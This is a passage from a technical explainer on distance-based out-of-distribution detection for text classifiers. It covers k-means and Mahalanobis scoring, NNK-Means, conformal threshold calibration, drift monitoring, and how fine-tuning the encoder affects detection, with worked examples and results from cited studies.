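| 7 | Every training point | 0 | 0.2 |

With M = 1, the score is the distance to the overall mean. Here the mean falls in the gap between the two groups, so the detector rates an input in the gap as more familiar than an ordinary one. With M equal to the number of training points, every point is its own centre and the score is the 1-NN distance. The problem with strays can return at a much smaller M, as it does here at M = 3, where the stray has its own centre.

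The number of centres that works on text can be much larger than the number of classes. Gulati and colleagues tried 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 centres and chose 2,000 for CLINC150, which has 15,000 training requests in 150 intents. That is an average of about 13 centres per intent and 7.5 requests per centre, so each centre represents a small group of similar requests rather than a whole intent.

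On Banking77, the chosen number of centres was 2,000 when a quarter of the intents were in-distribution and 4,000 when half were. Those settings have about 2,250 and 4,500 training questions, so k-means was close to 1-NN. Both detectors had an AUROC of 94.10% in the first setting and 95.03% in the second.

They chose the number of centres, M, by AUROC on validation data that included the OOD classes, which a designer without OOD examples can't do. Minimising the total squared distance from training points to their centres can't replace this method, because with the best centres that total keeps falling as M grows and reaches zero when every training point has its own centre.

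### Using class labels

K-means ignores labels, so one cluster can mix questions about lost cards with questions about found ones. Class-wise k-means runs the algorithm separately on each class and scores an input by its distance to the nearest centre of any class:

s(h) = min over classes c and centres m of ‖h − μ_{c,m}‖.

The score has the same form as before, and labels affect only where the centres are placed. As with class-wise k-NN, mislabelled examples can now make detection worse, here by pulling a centre towards questions from another class.

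With one centre per class, the score is the distance to the nearest class mean. The Mahalanobis distance starts from the same means and adds a correction for how widely the training data vary in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the version that most OOD detectors use. It needs the mean of each class and a single covariance matrix S for all of them:

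μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ h_i, summing over the N_c training examples of class c

S = (1/N) Σ (h_i − μ_{c(i)})(h_i − μ_{c(i)})ᵀ, summing over all N training examples, where c(i) is the class of example i

s(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The diagonal of S contains the variance of each coordinate around the class means, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Multiplying by the inverse, S⁻¹, puts less weight on differences in directions where the training data vary more. The formula gives the squared distance, which ranks inputs in the same order as the distance.

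For example, suppose embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5 within each class. One input is 3 away from its class mean along the first coordinate, and another is 1.5 away along the second. The first input is farther by Euclidean distance. By Mahalanobis distance, the first is 3/3 = 1 away and the second is 1.5/0.5 = 3 away, so the second looks more out-of-distribution. If the covariance matrix S were the identity matrix, the two measures would agree.

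*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies the formula to two classes of text, safe and unsafe prompts. The detector averages the token vectors from the second-to-last layer, computes the distance to each class mean, and compares the smaller distance with a threshold. The method also works without labels if all the training data counts as one class. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) includes such a detector as a baseline, with one mean and one covariance matrix for all ID queries. This baseline is the M = 1 case of k-means with rescaled directions.

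### Why a classifier suggests Gaussian classes

The Mahalanobis distance is the right measure of unfamiliarity if each class forms a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same covariance. The logarithm of the density of class c at h is then, apart from a constant,

−½(h − μ_c)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ_c) = −½hᵀS⁻¹h + μ_cᵀS⁻¹h − ½μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c.

The term −½hᵀS⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it cancels when computing class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in h, like the logits in the last layer of a neural classifier. Lee and colleagues take this as a reason to expect a trained classifier's embeddings to be roughly Gaussian within each class.

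The Mahalanobis distance keeps the term that cancels in the class probabilities, so it can show that an input is far from every class even when the probabilities strongly favour one. Suppose two equally common classes have means −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. An input at 1, exactly on a class mean, has an 88% probability of belonging to that class. An input at 10 is far from both classes, but its probability of belonging to the same class is almost 100%. Its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearer mean is 81, compared with 0 for the input at 1.

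In the first results, on images, two additions to the Mahalanobis distance greatly improved detection. Lee and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and photographs of house numbers as OOD, and set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. The maximum softmax probability detected 32.5% of the OOD images, and the plain Mahalanobis distance detected 54.5%. The Mahalanobis rate rose to 96.4% when they also altered each input slightly to lower its distance and combined scores from several layers of the network. Later detectors mostly use a single layer near the end of the network, so the plain version is closer to current practice.

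### When the Gaussian assumption fails

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well on embeddings with other shapes, so its success doesn't show that the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In a plot of the network's outputs, the two classes had clearly different spreads.

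When two classes differ in spread, a shared covariance misjudges distances to both. Suppose two classes of equal size have standard deviations of 1 and 3. The average variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the shared standard deviation is 2.24. An input 3 away from the mean of the compact class is 3 standard deviations out using that class's own standard deviation, but only 1.34 using the shared one. An input 6 away from the mean of the wide class is 2 standard deviations out using its own, but 2.68 using the shared one, so the detector wrongly ranks it as further out than the first input.

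Giving each class its own covariance matrix S_c corrects this, but it requires two changes. A wide class has a lower density at its centre than a compact one, so the score must include the logarithm of the determinant of S_c, a measure of the class's overall spread:

s(h) = min over c of [(h − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c) + log det S_c].

With a shared covariance, the extra term is the same for every class and can be dropped. Sharing also reduces the number of examples needed per class. A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has an inverse only if the examples vary in all 768 directions. Banking77 has about 170 questions per intent, which can vary around their mean in at most about 169 directions. In the remaining directions, the estimated variance is zero, and the formula would have to divide by zero. Combining all 77 intents gives thousands of examples and usually solves the problem. One of the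 tests by Zhang and colleagues has only ten examples of each of 50 intents, so even the shared matrix would have no inverse.

Ahuja and colleagues dealt with this by projecting the embeddings onto fewer directions that kept 99.5% of the variance, which in some cases removed up to 90% of the dimensions. They then compared shared and separate covariances on networks trained on images. With handwritten digits as ID and pictures of clothing as OOD, sharing made little difference in the network's last layer, where the AUROC was 92.1% with a shared covariance and 91.8% with separate ones. In the layer before it, the kind from which most distance-based detectors take their embeddings, the AUROC was 75.3% with a shared covariance and 93.5% with separate ones.

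A single class can also consist of several groups. "Unsafe prompts", for example, may include requests for malware and requests for help with fraud. If these are separate in the embedding, the class mean may lie in the gap between them, as the overall mean did in the example with M = 1. A Gaussian mixture model can fit such a class by describing it as several Gaussian distributions, but it needs enough examples to estimate each one.

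Variation in vector length is another common cause of failure. The vectors of a Gaussian class in a high-dimensional space normally have similar lengths, but in several of the image networks that Müller and Hein tested, the lengths varied far more. On SwinV2-B, both ID and OOD images with short vectors got low OOD scores, so the detector accepted many OOD images. Plain black or single-colour images often have short vectors, and the Mahalanobis detector did badly on 10 of 17 test sets of simple synthetic images like these. With normalised vectors, it did well on all 17.

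Normalising the vectors also made the classes' spreads more alike. On that network, Müller and Hein's measure of the mismatch between each class's covariance and the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 (zero is a perfect match). The share of OOD images missed fell from 58.2% to 31.3% on a set checked to contain no ID objects. But another network already had well-behaved vector lengths and a mismatch of only 0.05, and normalisation increased its average miss rate by 2.6 points. So normalisation helps mainly when it corrects a poor fit.

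In *MahaVar* (2026), normalisation raised the Mahalanobis distance's average AUROC over six sets of OOD images from 66.9% to 82.8%, above the energy score's 80.3%. But on CIFAR-10 images, which were among the OOD images most similar to the training data, the distance with normalisation reached only 77.0%, below the maximum softmax probability's 78.5%.

A different correction, the relative Mahalanobis distance, is the ordinary distance minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. Jie Ren and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for OOD inputs that resemble the training data. If an input is unusual in a way unrelated to its class, such as its length, both distances rise and the difference changes less. In Müller and Hein's comparison, the relative distance missed 41.8% of OOD images on average, only 0.7 points fewer than the ordinary distance. With normalised vectors,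 it missed 38.9%, four points more than the ordinary distance.

Even a perfect Gaussian fit can't recover information that the embedding has lost. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that averaging token vectors can give ID and OOD texts the same embedding. For example, a text with token vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has the same average, (0, 0), as a text with token vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1). Every distance computed from the averages, including k-NN and k-means distances, is therefore the same for both texts.

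### Tests of clustering and training methods

Since the best way to cluster depends on the shape of the embeddings, it should also depend on how the encoder was trained. Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, tested this on images, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the ID data. They trained networks in three ways:

- ordinary classifier training
- supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together
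- self-supervised contrastive training, which uses no labels and pulls together altered copies of the same image

They then grouped the embeddings by class, by k-means or by a Gaussian mixture, or treated them all as one cluster, and compared cosine similarity with the Mahalanobis distance.

Dividing the data into clusters is of little use if the embedding doesn't separate them. Supervised contrastive training on CIFAR-10 produced well-separated clusters. When k-means divided the images into ten clusters without using the labels, about 90% of the images in a typical cluster came from the same class, so detection was about as good with k-means clusters as with the true classes. Self-supervised training produced overlapping classes, and the Mahalanobis distance to a single overall mean then did best in almost all cases.

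On CIFAR-100, however, ordinary training with one cluster per class and cosine similarity beat both kinds of contrastive training. Cosine similarity also beat the Mahalanobis distance whenever the clusters were the true classes. One likely reason is that Sinhamahapatra and colleagues estimated a separate covariance for each cluster. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for the 2,048 coordinates of their larger network's embeddings. The result is thus weak evidence against a covariance shared by all clusters.

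They also measured the radius that contained 95% of each cluster's training images. The largest radius was almost 2.5 times the smallest, which suggests that each cluster needs its own threshold. But a single threshold for all clusters did slightly better in most cases, perhaps because the clusters overlapped. So correcting for cluster size, as in the example with 0 and 9, may not help on real data.

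A smaller network changed the ranking again, with self-supervised training ahead of both methods that used labels. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear winner and not even a solid trend, yet". Their networks and data were all for images, so the rankings are weak evidence about text. The dependence on the embedding is more likely to carry over, so the number of clusters and the distance measure need testing again whenever the encoder changes. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025), which uses k-means on motion-sensor data, neither cosine similarity nor the Mahalanobis distance did significantly better than Euclidean distance.

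### Soft clustering with NNK-Means

K-means describes each training vector by a single centre, so an input that falls between two centres looks unfamiliar. Soft clustering describes a vector as a mixture of several centres. *NNK-Means* (Shekkizhar and Ortega, 2021) presents a soft clustering method for summarising datasets, based on non-negative kernel regression (NNK). Gulati and colleagues (2024) applied it to OOD detection in text. They reconstruct each input as a mixture of nearby centres with non-negative weights, and use the reconstruction error as the OOD score.

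Let x₁, …, x_N be the training vectors, D a matrix with the M centres as its columns, and w_i the list of weights for x_i. The method looks for the centres and weights that minimise

Σ ‖x_i − D w_i‖², where every weight is at least 0 and each w_i has at most k non-zero weights.

As in k-means, two steps alternate:

1. Coding: keep the centres fixed. For each training vector, find its k nearest centres and the non-negative weights that rebuild it best.
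2. Updating: keep the weights fixed. Move the centres to the positions that minimise the total error, D = XWᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of X are the training vectors and the columns of W are their weights.

If every training vector has a weight of 1 on one centre and 0 on the others, WWᵀ gives the number of vectors in each cluster, and the update divides each cluster's sum by that number. K-means is therefore a special case. For the cluster {0, 1, 2, 5}, the new centre is 8/4 = 2, the same as before. Shekkizhar and Ortega also prove that neither step can increase the total error, but as with k-means, this doesn't guarantee the best possible centres.

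To score an input q, the detector finds its k nearest centres d_m and the best weights θ_m. For vectors of length one, half the squared error is

½‖q − Σ θ_m d_m‖² = ½ − Σ θ_m (q · d_m) + ½ Σ Σ θ_m θ_l (d_m · d_l).

The middle term lowers the error when the chosen centres resemble the input. The last term raises the error when the centres resemble each other, so the method avoids spreading weight over near-duplicates. The general version replaces the dot products with a similarity function called a kernel. Gulati and colleagues leave out the ½ at the start, which doesn't affect the ranking as long as that term is the same for every input.

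A small example shows the difference from k-means. With centres at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the inputs (0.89, 0.45) and (0.89, −0.45) are both 0.46 from their nearest centre, so k-means gives them the same score. The first input lies between the centres, and a weight of 0.56 on each rebuilds it exactly, for an error of 0. The second lies outside them, and its best mixture is 0.89 times (1, 0), which leaves an error of length 0.45, or 0.1 after squaring and halving. Any positive weight on (0.6, 0.8) would increase that error. If negative weights were allowed, the two centres could rebuild every point in the plane, and no input would look unfamiliar.

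Replacing a single centre with a mixture of centres reduces false alarms for ID texts that fall between centres, but an OOD text can fall there too. In a test on newsgroup posts, Gulati and colleagues found OOD posts from science groups close to an ID group for advertisements, because they also involved buying or selling something. Three of these posts had errors between 0.16 and 0.24, while a genuine advertisement, which asked for unused beekeeping equipment, had an error of 0.44. A mixture doesn't help if the embedding groups texts by a feature other than the one that separates ID from OOD.

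The score is also related to whether the classifier will make a mistake. On Banking77 with 75% of the intents as ID, the median error was 0.149 for questions that the classifier got wrong and 0.025 for those it got right.

### Removing little-used centres

NNK-Means still needs a value for M. Gulati and colleagues therefore developed a second version that starts with many centres and removes those that few training vectors use. It calculates p_m, the share of all non-zero weights that belong to centre m, and adds a penalty to the coding step:

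minimise ½ Σ Σ θ_m θ_l (d_m · d_l) − Σ θ_m (q · d_m) − λ Σ θ_m log p_m.

The last part, the entropy term, uses the logarithm of p_m, which is negative because p_m is below 1, and the penalty is larger for rarely used centres. The paper prints the term with a plus sign, which would favour rare centres instead, contrary to the effect it describes.

For example, suppose λ is 0.1 and an input has a similarity of 0.8 to a centre with a 1% share and 0.9 to a centre with a 0.1% share. Subtracting the penalties of 0.46 and 0.69 leaves 0.34 and 0.21, so the algorithm assigns the input to the more popular centre even though that centre is less similar. Over many rounds, rare centres lose their remaining training vectors, and the algorithm deletes any centre whose share reaches zero. The algorithm sets λ to 0 for the last two rounds of training and when scoring new inputs, so the penalty affects which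 centres remain but isn't part of the OOD score.

With a quarter of the newsgroups as ID and λ = 0.1, fewer than 100 of 2,000 starting centres remained, which took 97% less storage than k-NN, and the AUROC was about the same or better. In their main comparisons, Gulati and colleagues used weaker penalties, with λ between 0.01 and 0.05 for the version that ignores labels. The method replaces one setting with another, because the designer still has to choose λ.

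Penalising rare centres carries the risk described earlier for isolated training points. If an unusual but valid intent has only a few examples, its centre is among the first removed, and questions about it may then look OOD.

### Storage and speed

On CLINC150, NNK-Means stores 2,000 centres instead of the 15,000 training vectors that k-NN needs. For vectors of 768 numbers, that is about 6 megabytes instead of 46. The Mahalanobis distance needs even less memory because, as *ReMaD* (2026) notes, it requires only the class means and one covariance matrix. For 150 intents, these take up about 3 megabytes.

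Gulati and colleagues measured how long each detector took to score the whole test set on the same graphics processor, not counting the time to compute the embeddings.

| Detector | 20 Newsgroups | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 1.41 s | 1.68 s | 7.01 s |
| k-means | 0.25 s | 0.49 s | 0.72 s |
| NNK-Means | 0.23 s | 0.44 s | 0.60 s |
| NNK-Means with entropy term | 0.23 s | 0.40 s | 0.59 s |
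| Mahalanobis | 0.04 s | 0.37 s | 0.64 s |
| Class-wise k-means | 2.27 s | 15.79 s | 79.32 s |
| Class-wise NNK-Means | 2.27 s | 16.68 s | 85.67 s |
| Class-wise NNK-Means with entropy term | 2.24 s | 15.51 s | 85.89 s |

On CLINC150, NNK-Means with the entropy term was almost 12 times as fast as k-NN. Most of that gain comes from using centres of any kind, since plain k-means, also with 2,000 centres, took 0.72 seconds. Soft clustering did not generally need fewer centres than k-means, although Gulati and colleagues list needing fewer as one of its advantages. Across their nine combinations of dataset and share of ID classes, the best-performing version of NNK-Means had fewer centres than k-means in two, the same number in two and more in five.

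Averaged over the 5,500 requests in the CLINC150 test set, k-NN took about 1.3 milliseconds per request and the fastest version of NNK-Means about 0.1. This difference hardly matters for a chatbot, but it grows with the training data. On AG News, which has tens of thousands of training stories, k-NN took 18.50 seconds, NNK-Means 1.44 and k-means 0.89.

The class-wise versions were slower than k-NN on all three datasets in the table, and took about 80 seconds or more on CLINC150, where the code went through the 150 intents one after another instead of in parallel. Class-wise k-means can easily avoid this by putting the centres of all classes in one list and searching it once, since the nearest centre of any class is the nearest of all the centres. Class-wise NNK-Means has to find a separate set of weights for each class, so it needs more computation even when the classes run in parallel.

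## Setting the threshold

A score only ranks texts from more to less familiar. Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the ranking into decisions, usually without any examples of the OOD texts that will arrive. The standard method needs only ID texts. For example, a bank could set aside 1,000 customer questions that weren't used to train the encoder or build the detector, score them, and use the 95th percentile, the 950th score from the bottom, as the threshold. If that score is 0.40, the detector flags anything above 0.40 and will wrongly flag about 5% of future ID questions.

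The 95% figure is a convention. Using the 99th percentile would cut false alarms to about 1%, but the detector would miss more OOD texts, and the held-out questions can't show how many more. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that ID data are enough to set a tolerable false-alarm rate, but that weighing false alarms against misses requires OOD data.

### Why the stored training texts give the wrong threshold

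The threshold is set on held-out texts because a k-NN detector gives its own stored texts scores that are too low. With k = 1, every stored text is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so the 95th percentile of the scores is also zero, and the detector would flag every new text that isn't an exact copy of a stored one. With a larger k, each stored text still counts as one of its own k neighbours, so its score is the distance to its (k − 1)-th neighbour among the other texts. This lowers the threshold noticeably for k = 3 and hardly at all for k = 1,000.

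K-means has a similar problem because it places the centres as close as possible to the training texts. In one of the Banking77 settings described earlier, 2,000 centres represented about 2,250 questions. If every centre has at least one question, at least 1,750 questions have a centre to themselves and score zero.

The two remedies are the held-out set and leave-one-out scoring, which compares each training text with all the others. For the seven training points used earlier (0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 11 and 12), the leave-one-out 1-NN distances are 3 for the stray point at 5 and 1 for the rest, instead of all being 0. Leave-one-out scoring adds little computation for k-NN, since the detector can search for k + 1 neighbours and ignore the text itself. For k-means, the centres must be refitted for each text left out. Cross-validation is quicker. It splits the texts into ten parts, fits the centres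 to nine, scores the tenth, and repeats this for each part.

Leave-one-out scoring is reasonable for an encoder used as released, but an encoder fine-tuned on the stored texts needs a held-out set that was not used in its training. Fine-tuning may have moved the vectors of the stored texts closer together, and removing one vector from the store doesn't undo this.

### Conformal p-values

With few held-out texts, the percentile rule causes more false alarms than intended. If there are 20, the 95th percentile is the 19th-lowest score. A new ID text exceeds it when its score is one of the two highest among the 21 texts, which happens 2/21 or 9.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

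Conformal p-values correct this. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define the p-value of a new text as its rank among n held-out ID texts:

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

The detector flags a text if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the designer will accept. With n = 20 and α = 5%, it flags a text only if its score is above all 20 held-out scores, which happens for an ID text with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. With n = 1,000, the correction makes little difference, because the plain percentile rule gives a false-alarm rate of 5.1%.

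The proof assumes only that a new ID text and the held-out texts are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The new text's score is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks (ties only make the test more conservative), so the probability that p is at most α is at most α. This holds for any encoder and any distance, but the detector must be fixed before it scores the held-out texts. A designer who uses those texts to choose k therefore needs a fresh set for the threshold.

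The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that scored texts at random would satisfy it, flagging 5% of ID texts and only 5% of OOD texts. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that, in screening for unsafe text, controlling false alarms does not limit the share of unsafe cases the detector misses.

### How many held-out texts are needed

The guarantee is also an average over all the held-out sets that the bank might have drawn. With the one it did draw, the true false-alarm rate may be higher or lower. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use an earlier result to describe how much it varies. If scores are continuous, the true rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For an intended rate of 5%, this gives:

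| Held-out texts | Average true rate | Range in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5% | 2.0% to 9.0% |
| 999 | 5% | 3.9% to 6.2% |

A designer who wants more assurance can raise the p-values slightly, using corrections by Bates and colleagues that make all the p-values valid at once for, say, 90% of possible held-out sets. With n = 1,000, one of these corrections raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, so the detector flags fewer texts and misses more OOD ones.

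The number of held-out texts also limits how small a p-value can be. With n held-out texts, the minimum is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with 99 cannot flag anything at a false-alarm rate below 1%. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. For Banking77, holding out 999 questions would leave the detector with about 13 fewer stored examples of familiar text per intent.

### When OOD texts are rare

If nearly all messages are ID, most flags will be wrong even at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are OOD, and the detector flags 5% of the ID messages and 90% of the OOD ones. It then raises 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false alarms and catches 90 OOD messages. Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct.

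A high AUROC doesn't rule this out. AUROC averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate, including rates of 30% or 60% that no bank would accept. The next table assumes that ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their means are far enough apart to give an AUROC of 95%.

| ID messages flagged | False alarms | OOD messages caught, out of 100 | Share of flags that are correct |
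|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 75 | 13% |
| 1% | 99 | 50 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 22 | 69% |

The AUROC is the same in every row, but no threshold both catches most of the OOD messages and keeps most of the flags correct.

If staff have to check every flag, the bank may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. To keep this rate at or below α for a batch of m messages, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts their p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most jα/m, and flags the first j messages. Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all use the same held-out texts, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, again on average over held-out sets.

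This requires much smaller p-values than before. With m = 10,000 and α = 10%, flagging 100 messages requires the 100th smallest p-value to be at most 0.001, which is possible only with at least 999 held-out texts. Flagging a single message requires a p-value of at most 0.00001, and therefore at least 99,999 held-out texts.

Leave-one-out scoring can make a large difference when data is scarce, because every training example also supplies a calibration score. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, tested this with k-NN on small tables of measurements, aiming for at most 10% of flags to be wrong. On a table of 223 records, fewer than half of which were available for training and calibration, k-NN found 7% of the outliers with a separate held-out set and 60% with leave-one-out scoring. On average, 6% of the leave-one-out flags were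 wrong, which is within the target. However, the method lacks the exact guarantee because it uses the same examples for fitting and calibration. With a different detector and bootstrap resampling, another way of reusing the data, the share of wrong flags reached 19% on one dataset.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026), which covers the same kind of p-value, gives upper limits on the share of flags that are wrong, and these limits hold at every threshold simultaneously. A team can therefore choose the threshold after looking at the results.

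### A new encoder needs a new threshold

Thresholds don't transfer between encoders because encoders spread texts out differently. With one encoder, a typical banking question might have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to its nearest neighbour, or a distance of 0.45 between normalised vectors. With another, the similarity might be 0.5 and the distance 1. A distance threshold of 0.6 that suits the first encoder would flag nearly everything with the second, even if both rank ID and OOD texts equally well and so have the same AUROC.

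Fine-tuning an encoder has the same effect, since it moves the vectors. So does changing k or the number of stored texts. In the theorem of Sun and colleagues, the cut-off distance depends on both, as well as on the number of dimensions and the share of inputs that are OOD. Recalibrating takes little compute, though, because it only requires scoring the held-out texts again.

### When the ID data drift

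A threshold can also go out of date while the detector stays the same. When customers adopt new words or the bank changes its products, legitimate questions move away from the stored ones. If scores are normally distributed and the ID scores rise by half a standard deviation, a threshold set for 5% false alarms produces 12.6%. For the bank with 9,900 ID messages, that is about 1,250 false alarms instead of 495.

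If the mix of familiar topics has changed, the designer can reweight the held-out texts. For example, if questions about travel rise from 10% to 20% of ID messages, each held-out travel question counts twice in the p-value and every other question counts 80/90 = 0.89 times. Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that reweighting works only where the old and new data overlap. If the bank starts offering mortgages and no held-out question mentions them, the bank has no examples to reweight and has to collect new ones.

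The bank can detect drift by monitoring the p-values over time. Without drift, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a long run of small ones is suspicious. One test that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe keeps a running product, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/√p after each message. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, one of 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5, and one of 1 halves it. Six consecutive p-values of 0.04 would raise it from 1 to 244. If the data have not changed, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. This guarantee requires each p-value to remain valid given the earlier ones, which a fixed held-out set doesn't strictly ensure. A high product can come from drift in the ID data or from a wave of OOD messages, so someone still has to read some of the messages.

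Letting the detector update itself is riskier. If it adds every message it accepts to its store, one OOD message that it wrongly accepts makes similar ones look familiar, so it accepts those too. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies this feedback. When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, detectors that added incoming data to their reference collections without safeguards scored 16.3 AUROC points lower than the same detectors left unchanged, and their false-alarm rates no longer matched the intended ones. The paper proposes admitting an input only if the evidence for it passes a fixed threshold that doesn't depend on what the detector has already added.

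### Choosing k or M with OOD examples

Setting the threshold requires no OOD data, but researchers often choose k in k-NN or M in k-means on a validation set that contains OOD examples, as Gulati and colleagues did for M. If those examples come from the same source as the OOD test data, the detector has an advantage it won't have in use, when nobody knows what OOD text will arrive. In some early papers, researchers even tuned their detectors on the test data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image detectors, introduced separate OOD validation data to prevent this.

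Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much such tuning inflates a detector's AUROC. They tuned detectors on one half of an OOD image set and tested them on the other half, then repeated the test with detectors tuned only on other OOD sets. The difference in AUROC is the part that depends on tuning with data from the same OOD set.

| What they tuned | Gap with ImageNet as ID | Gap with CIFAR-100 as ID |
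|---|---|---|
| One constant | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| A linear function of the whole embedding | 7.3 points | 19.8 points |

On CIFAR-100, the linear function appeared to reach an AUROC of 94.5%, but it reached only 74.7% on OOD sets not used for tuning, compared with 80.8% for a score with nothing to tune. When Lee and Kang chose the single constant on one designated validation set and tested it on all the sets, the gap was almost zero. K and M are also single settings, so tuning them probably inflates results by a point or two rather than twenty. That is still enough to reverse the order of two detectors whose AUROCs differ by less than a point.

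Tuning on unrepresentative OOD data can do more harm. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), Mondal, Xie and colleagues chose k for an ImageNet detector using images of random noise as the OOD examples. The detector's AUROC on photographs of plants was 63.8%, compared with 86.4% when they chose k using slightly altered ImageNet images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the choice of examples made almost no difference.

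Their own method needs no outside data. They hide some of the ID classes, retrain the network on the rest, and look for the settings that best detect the hidden classes, averaged over several random choices of hidden classes. For k-NN on ImageNet, this gave an AUROC of 86.0% on the same photographs. A bank could do the same by hiding ten of its 77 intents at a time. If it used an encoder as released, it would only need to leave those intents out of the store, with no retraining. However, hiding intents simulates a new-class shift, so the best k for detecting them may not be the best for text from outside banking.

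## Pretrained and fine-tuned embeddings

Fine-tuning an encoder changes which texts lie close together. It also changes the scale of the distances, which a new threshold would correct. With an encoder used as released, distance-based detectors are very good at catching text from a different source but poor at catching new classes from the same source. Fine-tuning on class labels makes new classes easier to detect but makes text from other sources harder to detect.

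### What each kind of training rewards

RoBERTa, the encoder in most of these experiments, was pretrained to fill in hidden words in a large and varied collection of text. Knowing whether a passage comes from a film review, a news story or a forum post helps with that task, so the embeddings reflect source, subject and style. Questions to a bank share these features, so the encoder places them in one small region. A banking question with an unseen intent therefore falls among those with known intents, whereas a film review falls far away.

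Fine-tuning adds a classification layer and adjusts the whole network to predict the labels. The usual objective is the cross-entropy loss, which for a text of class y is

−log( exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f_j) ),

the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. The loss depends on the embedding only through the logits f_j. Every training text in the bank's data is about banking, so that feature can't help to tell one intent from another, and the loss gives the network no reason to keep it.

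Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, turned this argument into a theorem. They suppose that training minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where x is the input, z its embedding, y the label, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term penalises an embedding for keeping details of the input, and the second rewards it for revealing the label. Domain features are those that show which source an input comes from. If all the training data come from one source, and these features are independent of the ones that determine the class, keeping them adds to the penalty without earning any reward. The best embedding therefore contains no information about the source.

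Ordinary training has no explicit penalty on I(x; z), and real networks compress their inputs only partly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem explains why fine-tuning should make domain shift harder to detect, but only experiments can measure how much harder.

### Nine pairs of datasets

In 2023, Uppaal and colleagues ran the main comparison on text. They tested RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, on nine pairs of ID and OOD data. Seven pairs combine newsgroup posts with text from an unrelated task, and one combines long film reviews with short ones. The ninth splits NewsCategory into ID and OOD categories and is the only new-class shift.

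They compared the pretrained encoder with versions that they had fine-tuned for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, in three ways:

- cross-entropy alone
- task-adaptive pretraining, which continues the exercise of filling in hidden words on the ID texts for three epochs before cross-entropy training
- supervised contrastive training, which adds a second loss to cross-entropy

For text i, the contrastive loss is

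−(1/|P(i)|) Σ log( exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ).

The embeddings z have length one. The outer sum runs over P(i), the other texts of the same class in the current batch, and the inner sum runs over all the other texts in the batch. The loss falls as texts of the same class move closer together and texts of different classes move apart. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. If a text has a similarity of 0.8 to the only other text of its class and 0.6 to the only text of another class, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.88 at τ = 0.1 and 0.57 at τ = 0.7.

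The table gives FPR95, here the share of OOD texts that the detector misses. RTE and MNLI contain sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from the other, and Multi30K contains image captions.

| ID → OOD | k-NN, pretrained | k-NN, cross-entropy | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 0.0% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups → MNLI | 0.0% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 16.6% |
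| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups → IMDB | 1.9% | 29.2% | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups → Multi30K | 0.0% | 26.4% | 0.0% | 17.5% |
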